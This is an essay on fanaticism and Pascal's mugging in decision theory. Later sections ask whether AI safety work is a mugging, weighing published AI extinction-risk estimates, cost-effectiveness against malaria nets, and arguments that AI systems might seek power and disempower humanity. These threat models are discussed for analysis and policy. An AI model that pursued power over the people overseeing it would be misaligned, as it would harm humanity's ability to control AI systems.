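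A fanatic will give up on a finite prize if its probability is low enough, but will pursue an infinite prize at any probability above zero. Beckstead and Thomas imagine our distant descendants dividing their resources between building an excellent finite utopia and looking for a way to produce infinite value. The descendants are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible, and they are right. If they are fanatics, they will probably still spend almost everything on the search, and each failure will make them more certain that it is hopeless but will never give them a reason to stop.

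This might change little today. Whatever helps civilisation to survive and flourish probably also gives it the best chance of finding infinite value, if any exists. But the reasons would be bizarre. For example, the main reason not to smoke would be that people who live longer are more likely to be alive if medicine discovers how to make life infinite, and the awfulness of lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

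A person who rejects fanaticism for these reasons may still have to act like a fanatic if they have any doubts. Suppose that they treat doubts about what is valuable like any other uncertainty, and that they prefer one option whenever every theory they take seriously favours it. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, their utility is then a weighted sum of the utilities in those theories:

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

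Every weight α is above zero, so if u₁ has an upper bound and u₂ doesn't, the weighted sum has no upper bound, however small α₂ is. One way to avoid this is to follow whichever theory seems most likely and ignore the rest. Beckstead and Thomas allow that their result may be an objection to handling moral doubt with a weighted sum rather than a reason to become a fanatic.

### A tiny shift in a middling probability

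All of these arguments compare a sure good with a tiny chance of a larger one. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, pointed out that people almost never face that choice. A voter's candidate might already have a 50 percent chance of winning, which the vote raises very slightly. Similarly, humanity might survive without a particular donation or go extinct despite it. In both cases, each outcome has a substantial probability whether or not the person acts, and acting changes the probabilities only slightly.

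The table shows two choices with the same expected gain.

| | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny probability | 1 unit for certain | 2 in a million chance of 1,000,000 units |
| Tiny shift | 49.9999% chance of 1,000,001 units, otherwise 1 unit | 50.0001% chance of 1,000,000 units, otherwise nothing |

In both rows, the safe option adds one unit to whatever happens, and the risky one adds two chances in a million of winning a million units. Most people who think taking the risky option is fanatical in the first row will think the same in the second. But the second row contains no small probabilities for a rule to ignore.

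People usually describe voting and giving to prevent extinction as having a tiny probability of changing the outcome, because they think about the difference they make. That probability is indeed tiny for one vote. Tarsney thinks people should care about how things turn out, not about the difference they personally make. On that view, it is more accurate to say that a vote or donation slightly shifts the probability of an outcome. D, the chance of making the difference, is then a difference between two probabilities, and ignoring probabilities below a floor doesn't remove it.

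Someone who applies a probability floor to the difference they make has to ignore any difference whose probability falls below it, even when the stakes and the baseline risk are well established. Kosonen's asteroid case illustrates a possible consequence.

### Why no rule can refuse every tiny shift

To capture the usual dislike of fanaticism, a rule would have to refuse tiny shifts in general. There would be some sure improvement and some probability p such that the rule always prefers the improvement to a shift of p or less from a worse outcome to a better one. This would hold however far apart the two outcomes are, and however likely each was to begin with. Tarsney proves that such a rule must break one of three very weak principles:

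- For every outcome, there is a better one.
- Getting a better outcome for certain is preferable to getting a worse one for certain.
- Preferences don't go round in a circle.

To keep the example small, let p be a quarter and the sure improvement be one extra unit of good. The example has four equally likely states of the world and five prospects.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
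|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| P1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| P2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| P3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| P4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The baseline is 0 in state 1 and 5 in the other three states. Adding one unit in every state gives P1. Shifting the remaining quarter of the probability from 0 to 5 gives P0. The rule ranks the sure improvement above the shift, so it ranks P1 above P0.

With a baseline of 1 in states 1 and 2 and 6 in the others, adding one unit everywhere gives P2, and moving a probability of 1/4 from the value 1 to the value 6 gives each value the same probability as in P1. So the rule ranks P2 above P1. By the same reasoning, it ranks P3 above P2 and P4 above P3. At each step, three states gain one unit and one loses four.

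But P0 gives 5 units whatever happens and P4 gives only 4, so the rule must also rank P0 above P4, which makes its rankings cyclic.

For a p of one in a million, the proof uses a million states. Each step adds one unit in every state but one, a different one each time, and takes away a million units in that state. After a million steps, the person has 1,000,000 units in every state, one fewer than at the start. The proof doesn't depend on units. It works for any improvement that can be repeated, even if nobody can say how much better one outcome is than another.

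Tarsney compares this to ignoring many small risks of catastrophe one at a time. Each trade adds a small risk of heavy loss in return for an almost certain small gain, but together the trades guarantee a loss.

A rule can refuse all tiny shifts in probability if it accepts circular preferences. One such rule lines up each prospect's results from worst to best, compares them percentile by percentile, and prefers the prospect that is ahead almost everywhere, even if it is astronomically behind in some narrow range. It would always choose a sure benefit over a small enough cut in the risk of extinction. If it ignores differences in probability below 10⁻¹⁵, every circle of preferences has at least 10¹⁵ steps, so nobody is likely to make money by exploiting it. Tarsney doesn't rule out accepting such circles but considers them a serious drawback. Still, this flaw in the theory may never affect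 what a person does if they face only a few hundred such choices in a lifetime.

### What a ceiling does to extinction risk

A utility function with a ceiling never produces circular preferences, so by Tarsney's theorem it can't refuse every tiny shift. The function described earlier, u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/k), shows how this goes wrong. Suppose x is now the number of lives still to come and k is a billion. Utility is practically 1 if humanity survives, with 100 billion more lives, and 0 if it goes extinct, with none. A donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain, which count whether or not extinction follows, or slightly reduce the risk of extinction.

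If humanity survives, the 1,000 extra lives add practically nothing to utility, because it is already at its maximum. If humanity goes extinct, they add one millionth. Their expected utility is therefore the risk of extinction divided by a million. Reducing the risk by some amount raises expected utility by the same amount, because extinction has a utility of 0 and survival has a utility of 1. So the donor should choose any reduction that removes more than a millionth of the existing risk.

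| Existing risk of extinction | Smallest cut worth more than 1,000 sure lives, by expected value | The same, with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 million |
| 1% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 trillion |

The ceiling makes the donor more cautious than expected value does when the risk is high, but more fanatical when the risk is below 1 percent. At a risk of 0.1 percent, the donor would give up 1,000 certain lives to cut the risk by just over one in a billion, which saves about 100 lives in expectation.

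Raising the stakes still doesn't help a mugger. If the surviving population were 10⁵⁰ instead of 100 billion, expected value would favour any cut above 10⁻⁴⁷, but the last column wouldn't change. In this example, though, the donor accepts tiny shifts because the future is likely to be good, not because anyone has promised more.

Tarsney considers a stricter version, in which every outcome at least as good as a trillion long, happy lives has the same utility. This comes close to ruling out every tiny shift. But once a trillion such lives are guaranteed, saving another person adds no utility, and he doesn't find this at all plausible.

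Tail discounting fails in a simpler way, because trimming the ends of the distribution does not remove extinction, as Kosonen noted. With a 50 percent risk of extinction and Buffon's threshold, the donor's smallest worthwhile reduction in risk is still about 1 in 100 million, the same as under plain expected value.

### Leaving some choices open

The theorem counts against any rule that always refuses tiny shifts, but it doesn't show that people must accept them. To get even a weak form of fanaticism from the same table, Tarsney must assume that a rational person can rank every pair of prospects, an assumption he is inclined to reject. He recommends a middle position in which a person may have no settled preference between a sure benefit and a tiny shift.

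Such a person might begin with only one preference in the table, for P0 over P4. Offered P1 in exchange for P0, they may take it and then treat that choice as binding. They may go on to take P2 and P3. Offered P4, they must refuse, because their earlier choices commit them to ranking P3 at least as high as P0, and P0 is better than P4. They end with P3, without having accepted a sure loss. With a million states, they could turn down tiny shifts 999,999 times before they had to stop to stay consistent.

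This allows one donor to keep choosing malaria nets over slight cuts in the risk of extinction, and another to do the opposite, without either being irrational. Tarsney grants that refusing such gambles for as long as possible might be unreasonable, and his only argument for the middle position over fanaticism is that fanaticism is so counterintuitive.

The middle position also has a drawback, which Russell illustrates with a choice between a mountain hike and a theatre show. Suppose someone has no preference between them, and adding a free sticker to the hike doesn't change this. They will toss a coin. Plan A gives them the hike and a sticker on heads, or the show on tails. Plan B gives them the show on heads, or the hike on tails. Plan A is better, since it offers the same chances of the hike and the show, plus a possible sticker. Yet however the coin lands, they won't prefer what A gives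 them to what B would have given. People with incomplete preferences therefore break the same principle about learning that the Indus Valley argument uses. Russell prefers to deny that such gaps exist, but acknowledges that this is controversial.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel treats decision theory as an optional tool. On this view, a person who finds that expected value leads to mad choices about a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance can decide without it. Proofs that every formal rule has some absurd consequence are then less alarming, because nobody has to follow one rule everywhere. But expected value works well for the risk of an engine failure, and a planner who sets it aside for smaller probabilities still has to say at what point to stop using it.

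## 2015 to 2026: is work on AI safety a Pascal's mugging?

In August 2015 Dylan Matthews, a journalist at the news site Vox, wrote about a weekend he spent at Google with people from the effective altruism movement. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (Ball, 2021) reprints his account of their case for work on AI risk. They granted that the chance of making a difference might be tiny, but said even an infinitesimal cut in the risk would save far more lives than fighting poverty, because 10⁵² future people might depend on it. Matthews objected that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything".

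He also complained that the probabilities were "literally just made up". Giving $1,000 to MIRI might cut the chance of AI killing everyone by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save 10³⁵ lives in expectation, or by something like 10⁻⁶⁶, which would save less than a trillionth of a life. He didn't believe anyone understood the risk well enough to tell which.

In Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander replied that nobody should put the chance that a donation averts catastrophe at a number like 10⁻⁶⁶. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sucks him into the air, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper then reports that Trump and Sanders have tied in the presidential election, and the researcher turns out to have won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for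 all these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵, which makes the whole story ten times likelier than an event with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁶.

Alexander overstated his case when he wrote that nothing is ever as improbable as 10⁻⁶⁶, since any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is. But 10⁻⁶⁶ is not a cautious guess, because it implies near-total confidence that the donation is useless, and a person who admits to knowing little about AI isn't entitled to that confidence. Ruling out 10⁻⁶⁶ doesn't establish 10⁻¹⁷, or show whether the donation helps or harms.

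Alexander said that people who worked on AI risk generally rejected the argument Matthews attacked, and Ryan Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* made the same point about MIRI. But Matthews had heard the argument from people at the conference, and that year a *New Yorker* profile of Nick Bostrom described Bostrom's calculation involving a billionth of a billionth of one percent.

### Wiblin's calculation

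The standard reply appeared that December. According to Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, most people in the field thought their chances were low but real, like a voter's chance of swinging an election. He had drawn that comparison before, in Overcoming Bias' *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*. This time he added an example of what such a person might believe:

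- Humanity has a 10 percent chance of creating a superintelligence within 100 years.
- There is a 30 percent chance that people can solve the safety problem by working on it harder and earlier.
- Five suitable people who start now and work on it for their whole careers raise the odds of a solution by a hundredth of that, or 0.3 percentage points.

The team then has a 0.1 × 0.003 chance of making the difference, or 3 in 10,000, which is 6 in 100,000 for each of its five members. As a check, Wiblin noted that five people would have added 20 percent to the effort then under way, so crediting them with a hundredth of the solution wasn't outlandish. The field has grown a great deal since 2015, and five newcomers would now be a much smaller share of it.

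Wiblin invited readers to call the numbers too optimistic. If all three are ten times too high, each person's chance falls to 6 in 100 million. If success decides whether the 8 billion people now alive survive, that chance is still worth about 480 lives in expectation. Alexander's post mentions a doctor who earns $150,000 and gives away a tenth of it. At about $4,000 a life, 40 years of such gifts to malaria charities would save around 150 people. So even if Wiblin's estimate is a thousand times too high, the work saves more lives in expectation than the doctor's gifts, although not by much, and this assumes that the work does no harm.

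The total doesn't depend on 10⁵² future people, and Wiblin thought this separated the work from a mugging. One commenter in a later debate put an individual's effect on the risk at about 50 in a million or less, close to Wiblin's figure, and still considered it Pascalian to spend a whole working life on such a chance. The commenter accepted voting because it takes only an hour. Another replied that people happily enter lotteries at 1 in 20,000 if the expected return is positive. The first commenter's objection is reasonable for somebody who wants their own life's work to succeed, but it has less force for somebody who only wants catastrophe to be less likely, because that person gains from a slight reduction in risk whoever gets the credit.

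### How high the risk estimates are

Wiblin's imagined researcher put the chance of anyone building a superintelligence within a century at only 10 percent. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported his remark alongside the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". A month later the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that a 30 percent chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position in some circles, without endorsing the figure.

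Those estimates come from people who are unusually worried, or who mix with people who are. Estimates in surveys are lower, but not tiny. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the median answer was a 5 percent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control.

People can take AI risk seriously without accepting the higher figures. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a January 2026 essay by the philosopher Richard Chappell, requires only a 1 percent chance that within a decade someone builds a technology we can't be confident of surviving. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price sets a lower threshold. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before anyone may ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million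 flights, and he treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that threatens the species. He thinks the mugging objection is reasonable in principle but irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities that experts claim are "very far from tiny".

Price is right about whether society should look into the danger, but a donor or a job-seeker also needs an estimate of D, the chance of making the difference.

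### Thornley's coin and the question of who is deciding

The example of the stranger who offers to fix God's coin toss in return for a wallet comes from *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley 2026), which the philosopher Elliott Thornley published in April 2026. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He argues that a high p(doom) doesn't rebut the charge that AI safety work is a Pascal's mugging, because the victim in the alley faces a 50 percent chance of hell and still shouldn't pay. But he also rejects the charge, because he thinks an individual's chance of averting an AI catastrophe isn't that small.

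Thornley supports his claim about individuals much less fully than his claim about p(doom). He says that the situation is still undecided, and that his readers can influence presidents and the heads of AI companies through a chain of at most about four steps. If each person in a four-step chain has a 1 in 10 chance of persuading the next, the message has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the leader. At 1 in 100 per step, the chance is 1 in 100 million. The leader must then act on the message, and the action must decide the outcome. Much of the world's population is also within four steps of such leaders, and by Hanson's counting argument, very few of them can be decisive.

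These odds are still vastly better than the "1 in a bajillion" that the victim assigns to the stranger's claim. A person who knows a legislator's staff, or who can do useful technical work, can skip several steps. One commenter thought a single conversation with a policymaker did far more good than almost anything else a person could do. Nobody produced evidence for that, but someone could partly check a claim like this against a lobbyist's records.

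The most useful reply concerned who is deciding. People who cite a high p(doom) are often arguing about what a government or society should do, and in that setting they are taking for granted that large efforts could greatly reduce the risk. Thornley accepted this. If a national government worries that it is being mugged, the missing premise is that a high risk is one the government could do a lot about, and he thought that premise uncontroversial enough to leave unspoken. For an individual, the matching premise is far too doubtful to leave out. The reply that fails for a job-seeker can therefore work for a minister. (Kosonen's asteroid case shows how much depends on whether people may count what they achieve together.)

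The premise can be false even for a government. Wiblin listed four possibilities. The safety problem may not need solving, it may be fairly easy, it may be a close call that depends on how hard people work and when they start, or it may be almost impossible. Effort matters mostly if it is a close call. Someone who puts p(doom) at 90 percent because they think the problem is hopeless is estimating a high risk but a low D for technical research. They can still favour stopping AI development, but then they have to estimate the chance that a government can stop it.

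Another commenter complained that Thornley was attacking a straw man, saying that everyone he knew who declined to fund AI safety did so because they thought the chance of a good influence was too low. Thornley answered that this was his point, and that this chance is the right thing to argue about.

### Eight million present lives

Gowers gives an example that already accounts for the chance that the work makes the difference. In the summer of 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers joined its scientific advisory panel because, he said, he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He wrote that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

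That treats 0.1 percent as a tenth of a percentage point, so that a risk of 10 percent would become 9.9 percent. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the result is 8.2 million. If 0.1 percent instead meant a thousandth of the 10 percent risk, the result would be 820,000. Neither figure includes future generations.

Suppose that 1,000 people contribute equally to the cut. Each then lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million, which saves 8,200 lives in expectation. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that pilots and safety inspectors still take care at about that level of probability.

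Suppose each mathematician could instead earn $150,000 a year for ten years and give all of it to malaria nets, which is about as demanding an alternative as anyone could propose. At $4,000 per life saved, each would save 375 people.

| Cut in the risk by all 1,000 | Each person's shift | Present lives per person | Better than 375 lives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 1 in a million | 8,200 | yes |
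| 0.01 points | 1 in 10 million | 820 | yes |
| 0.001 points | 1 in 100 million | 82 | no |
| 0.0001 points | 1 in a billion | 8 | no |

The break-even cut is about 0.0046 percentage points, roughly 1/22 of Gowers's figure. If the work achieves a larger cut, it looks like an ordinary good bet with long odds. A smaller cut can still justify the work, but only by counting people not yet born, and the smaller the cut, the more of them it takes.

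The weakest part of the argument is the 0.1 percent, which Gowers offers only as a hypothetical. He reports that Tsimerman expects an international treaty to do far more for safety than a better mathematical theory, especially in the short term. A thousand mathematicians might achieve the full 0.1 percent, a thousandth of that, or nothing. The arithmetic does show how much they would have to achieve, something most arguments about Pascal's mugging leave out.

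### When the future has to carry the case

Someone whose own estimate falls below the threshold has to ask how much the value of the future adds to the case for AI safety work. Economists and philosophers usually worry that it adds too much. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) tried to find out when it adds enough, and at what probabilities.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health work in poor countries buys 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on preventing an existential catastrophe has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance (one in 50 trillion) of making the difference between human survival and extinction over the next thousand years. He deliberately chose a figure unfavourable to the research. The benefit of survival lasts only until some later event cancels it. Another catastrophe might wipe out humanity anyway. Or, if humanity had died out, another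 intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place.

If people never settle other stars, the value of the research is close to

p × v / r

where p is the chance of making the difference, v is the value of civilisation per year (2 million, counting the health programme's whole benefit as 1) and r is the yearly chance of a cancelling event. With p at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, the research beats the health programme only if r is below 4 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 25 million a year. That is a great deal to ask of a civilisation stuck on one planet.

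In an alternative model, people spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light, and the value of civilisation grows with the volume of space they occupy, and so with the cube of time. The research is then worth more than the health programme if r is below about one in 5,500 a year. If r is one in 1,000 a year, the research is worth about a thousandth as much as the health programme, and if r is one in 100,000, it is worth 111,000 times as much. The paper's later version, which the Global Priorities Institute summarises, has somewhat stricter thresholds of about one in 7,400 with space settlement and one in 83 million without it.

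Nobody knows which model is right, and expected value favours whichever possibility has the largest payoff. Suppose someone gives one chance in 1,000 to the settlement model. Within it, they give one in 1,000 to a cancelling rate of no more than one in a million a year, and one in a million to a future in which the average star supports 10²⁵ lives at a time. The expected value of the research is then more than a hundred billion times that of the health programme. But if the three assumptions are independent, the probability that they all hold is only 10⁻¹². The research makes the difference with a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the argument now rests on a chance of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ that the assumptions hold and the research makes the difference.

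Tarsney proposes a way to measure how Pascalian a choice is. He applies tail discounting to both options, trimming slightly more probability from each tail at every step, and notes how much he has trimmed when the recommendation flips. If the case for the research disappears after he trims 10⁻¹⁸ from each tail, the choice is extremely Pascalian. Under more generous assumptions, he would have to trim 10⁻⁸ or more. He doubts that either number should be taken literally, and he leaves open how Pascalian a choice must be before anyone should distrust expected value.

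The assumption that matters most for AI safety is p. By Kosonen's conservative figures, $1 billion removes one part in 100,000 from the total risk, so $1 million removes one in 100 million. That is 500,000 times Tarsney's p, and neither figure comes from a measurement. With Kosonen's figure, the research is worth 0.02/r in Tarsney's model without space settlement, where r is the yearly chance of a cancelling event. It therefore comes out ahead whenever r is below 2 percent, without assuming starships or stars with 10²⁵ inhabitants. Even among people who agree about everything else, the case for the research is ordinary for those who accept something like Kosonen's figure and Pascalian for those who accept Tarsney's.

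### High risk as a reason for smaller stakes

David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* extends his argument that a higher risk doesn't raise the stakes. In his simplest model, removing a given fraction of this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. A cut of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher, so the same cut is worth a hundred times as much at a risk of 0.2 percent as at 20 percent.

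Defenders of astronomical stakes can answer that later centuries will be better or more populous. Thorstad tests this by letting the value of a century grow in proportion to its distance from now, or to the square of that distance. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, in multiples of the present century's value.

| Risk per century | Constant value | Growth in proportion to time | Growth with the square of time |
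|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 |

Growth helps at every level of risk, but it helps most for people who think the risk is low. If the risk is high, even an action that lowers it in every future century has little value. For example, if the risk is 20 percent a century, cutting it by a tenth in every century, to 18 percent, is worth as much as five-ninths of a century.

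The escape Thorstad takes most seriously is a "time of perils", a dangerous period that eventually ends. The value of reducing risk now depends heavily on how long that period lasts. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century during the danger and 0.1 percent afterwards. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 20 centuries of human survival if the danger ends with this century. That falls to 2.8 centuries if the danger lasts for ten centuries and 0.1 if it lasts for fifty, because humanity would probably die out before reaching safety. Thorstad thinks the evidence for a short time of perils is poor.

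So anyone who assumes both a high p(doom) and an astronomically valuable future needs to explain why the danger will soon pass. For AI, the obvious explanation is that a well-controlled superintelligence would help manage every other risk. That may be true, but it is a forecast about a machine nobody has built, and the astronomical part of the stakes depends entirely on it.

Thorstad's argument doesn't affect Gowers's eight million, who are already alive. It weakens the case of people whose D is so small that they need a vast V. If he is right, the charge of mugging is also harder to sustain, because a mugger needs an unlimited payoff and a century of human life is limited. He allows that reducing the risk may be valuable, but not astronomically so.

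### Probabilities without a track record

Many critics object, as Matthews did, that the numbers are made up. This objection applies to an estimate of 10 percent as much as to one of 10⁻¹⁷, and these critics have never claimed that the risk is tiny.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that published probabilities of extinction caused by AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can take a probability from the record of similar events, as a car insurer does, or from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Neither exists for extinction caused by AI, so they concluded that the published figures are personal judgements expressed as numbers. They pointed to a forecasting tournament in which AI experts gave a median of 3 percent for extinction by AI this century, while people with excellent records on ordinary forecasts gave 0.38 percent.

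The two risk estimates differ eightfold, but neither makes the work Pascalian. On Kosonen's assumptions, and counting only people now alive, AI safety does more good than malaria nets once the risk is above about 0.3 percent. The 3 percent estimate is well above that threshold, and the 0.38 percent estimate is just above it. The assumption that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk is much shakier, and no tournament has tested it. The complaint about unfounded numbers is strongest against D, though critics have applied it there least often.

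On the probability of disaster, Price argues that risk managers nearly always have to derive rough numbers from experts' qualitative judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put it at about 1 in 100. There were no large trials to settle the question. The engineers who built the seals that failed had asked to delay the launch, but their managers overruled them.

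The *Challenger* comparison is a good argument against waiting for statistics. But it gives AI forecasters a little too much credit, as Price partly concedes, because the *Challenger* engineers had designed the part in question and nobody has designed a superintelligence. It also makes the remedy look easier than it is, since *Challenger*'s managers could have waited for a warmer day, while a funder who takes the AI warnings seriously still has to find something that works.

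Price adds that those who dismiss a danger need a stronger case than those who want to investigate it, because dismissing a real danger does far more harm than investigating a false one. Some sceptics have tried to make that case by examining the arguments behind the numbers. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the claim that AI systems with almost any goal will seek power, because power is useful for almost anything. He grants that power is useful but denies that this settles what an agent will do. Money would help him with many of his aims too, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the law. The usual fears require a wide range of AI systems to want power badly enough to disempower humanity permanently, and he finds that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish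 this.

Part of Thorstad's evidence is that language models understand human values rather well. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how models would act, particularly the much more capable agents that companies have built since. Also, the conclusion of an incomplete argument could still be true. A reader whom Thorstad convinces might reasonably lower their estimate of the risk from 10 percent to 2 percent, but lowering it to one in a billion would take a positive reason to expect safety.

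Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract the arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The researchers paired opposed conclusions from different speakers and found that the conclusions in 82 percent of the pairs contradicted each other, mostly because the speakers held different views about causes or made different forecasts. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do at present. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people will be able to recover from failures.

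Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, but evidence can narrow those disagreements. An estimate of 10 percent may be badly calibrated, but it reflects a view about how AI systems develop and fail, and events can count for or against that view. A decade later, some of those events had impressed Matthews himself. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) argued that early sceptics had relied on institutional consensus and precedent, which turned out to be poor guides to the speed of progress. Having been right about progress is decent evidence of good judgement, but it is much weaker evidence about the danger, and weaker still about which projects would reduce it.

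### Muggings and honest long shots

If a bet isn't a mugging just because its probability is tiny or roughly estimated, there must be some other difference between the man with the magic spell and the warlord who will release medicine if it snows in Los Angeles. Kaczmarek looks for that difference in the models of the world under which each bet pays off.

His starting idea was that people may ignore outcomes that are too far-fetched, meaning those that would force them to change their picture of the world a great deal. Ten heads in a row is unlikely but requires no such change. The idea fails when someone is unsure which picture is right. Suppose a device in a garage will destroy the world if one theory of quantum gravity is true and do nothing if its rival is. For a physicist torn evenly between them, destruction is far-fetched on one theory and natural on the other. The physicist should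 not switch the device on just because destruction, averaged across the two theories, looks far-fetched enough to ignore.

He therefore brought probability back in as a person's confidence in different models. An outcome is outlandish if it happens only in models that together get a tiny share of that confidence. People may ignore outlandish outcomes however large the prize. All other outcomes, including very unlikely ones within a model they do believe, go through the usual expected value calculation. The mugger's magic spell works only in models that almost nobody believes, so the victim may treat paying him as a certain loss of pocket change.

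The rule also protects against a mugger who raises his offer. One person can do only so much, as we ordinarily understand the world, so a large enough promise has to involve magic or something like it, and the victim may disregard it. Liars can still cheat people within those limits, as the warlord might.

By this test, Gowers's thousand mathematicians are a long shot. They will very probably fail, but an informed person can imagine better theory helping to keep an AI system under control without scrapping physics. The star systems with 10²⁵ inhabitants in Tarsney's calculation are closer to the spell, if someone gives them one chance in a million on top of odds of a thousand to one against settlement. A planner who follows Kaczmarek may leave them out, which removes most of the hundred-billionfold advantage.

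The test has an implicit threshold, since someone must decide how small a share of confidence counts as tiny. The threshold applies to theories rather than events, which avoids the trouble with lotteries and shuffled cards. But it doesn't exclude an extreme long shot that works through entirely normal channels, such as a donation that lowers the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰. Under Kaczmarek's rule, that donation is still judged by its expected value, which favors it if the future is large enough.

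Whether work on AI safety counts as a Pascal's mugging also depends on who is judging. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow says that he doesn't think AI is intelligent or that present techniques will make it so, and that worrying about the prospect is at best a distraction. Someone that sure can treat superintelligence like the magic spell and ignore it without doing any arithmetic. Hubinger gives the same scenario a probability above 10%. Doctorow's confidence is hard to justify in a year when a Fields medallist left mathematical research partly because he saw little future in the kind he enjoyed. But the two disagree about what AI systems can become, and no rule for handling small probabilities will settle that.

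## 2022 to 2026: choosing which AI scenarios to act on

People who take advanced AI seriously still have to decide which scenarios to prepare for. In an essay published on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky argued that humanity was almost certain to lose control of AI. He warned readers, in earnest despite the date, against coping with that belief by acting on an assumption that would make their plan work. People who do this admit that the assumption is improbable but act on it anyway because everyone dies if it is false.

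The reasoning he attacked is a simple form of leverage weighting. If a plan achieves nothing when an assumption is false, all of its expected value comes from the worlds where the assumption is true, however improbable they are.

### Comfortable, improbable worlds

Yudkowsky pointed out that, in practice, people don't stop at one assumption. They meet another unwelcome possibility, decide that they are doomed if it is true, and assume that it isn't. If each assumption independently has a 20 percent chance of being true, the chance that three are all true is 0.8 percent.

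| Assumptions | Chance that all are true | Leverage needed to match a plan that needs none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5 |
| 2 | 4% | 25 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 125 |
| 5 | 0.032% | 3,125 |

A planner who makes three such assumptions is preparing for a scenario with less than a 1 percent chance of happening. Yudkowsky thought that expected utility could justify staking everything on an improbable assumption at most once, and that people who reason this way rarely count how many they have made. The chance falls more slowly if each assumption makes the next more likely. If the first has a 20 percent chance, and the second and third each have a 60 percent chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three hold is 7.2 percent.

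He also thought that planners overrate their schemes even within the worlds they have chosen. Nobody can fully test a method for controlling a superintelligence in advance, and surprises usually make a hard engineering problem harder. So he would give about a 50 percent chance to a scheme that looked certain to work, and practically none to one that looked 40 percent likely. Schemes for unlikely worlds can also do harm by taking people and money away from work suited to the likely one. His most fundamental objection was that anyone who benefits from a lucky surprise will probably have been preparing for the likely world when the surprise came.

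Yudkowsky didn't object to long odds as such. He wanted people to measure their work by how much it raised the log odds of survival, and he called this "dying with dignity". Each added bit of log odds doubles the odds of survival, and the table shows how that changes the probability.

| Chance of survival before | After doubling the odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.0001 |
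| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

One bit, a doubling of the odds of survival, adds 17 times as much to the probability of survival in a scenario with even odds as in one with a 1 percent chance. This is a reason to favour scenarios in which the outcome is close, and it gets stronger as the planner becomes more pessimistic about the likely scenario. Someone who gives the likely world a one-in-a-million chance of survival should, by expected value, prepare for an even-odds scenario as long as its probability is above about 1 in 167,000. Unlike in Pascal's mugging, the pull towards the remote scenario comes from despair about the likely one, not from anyone's promise.

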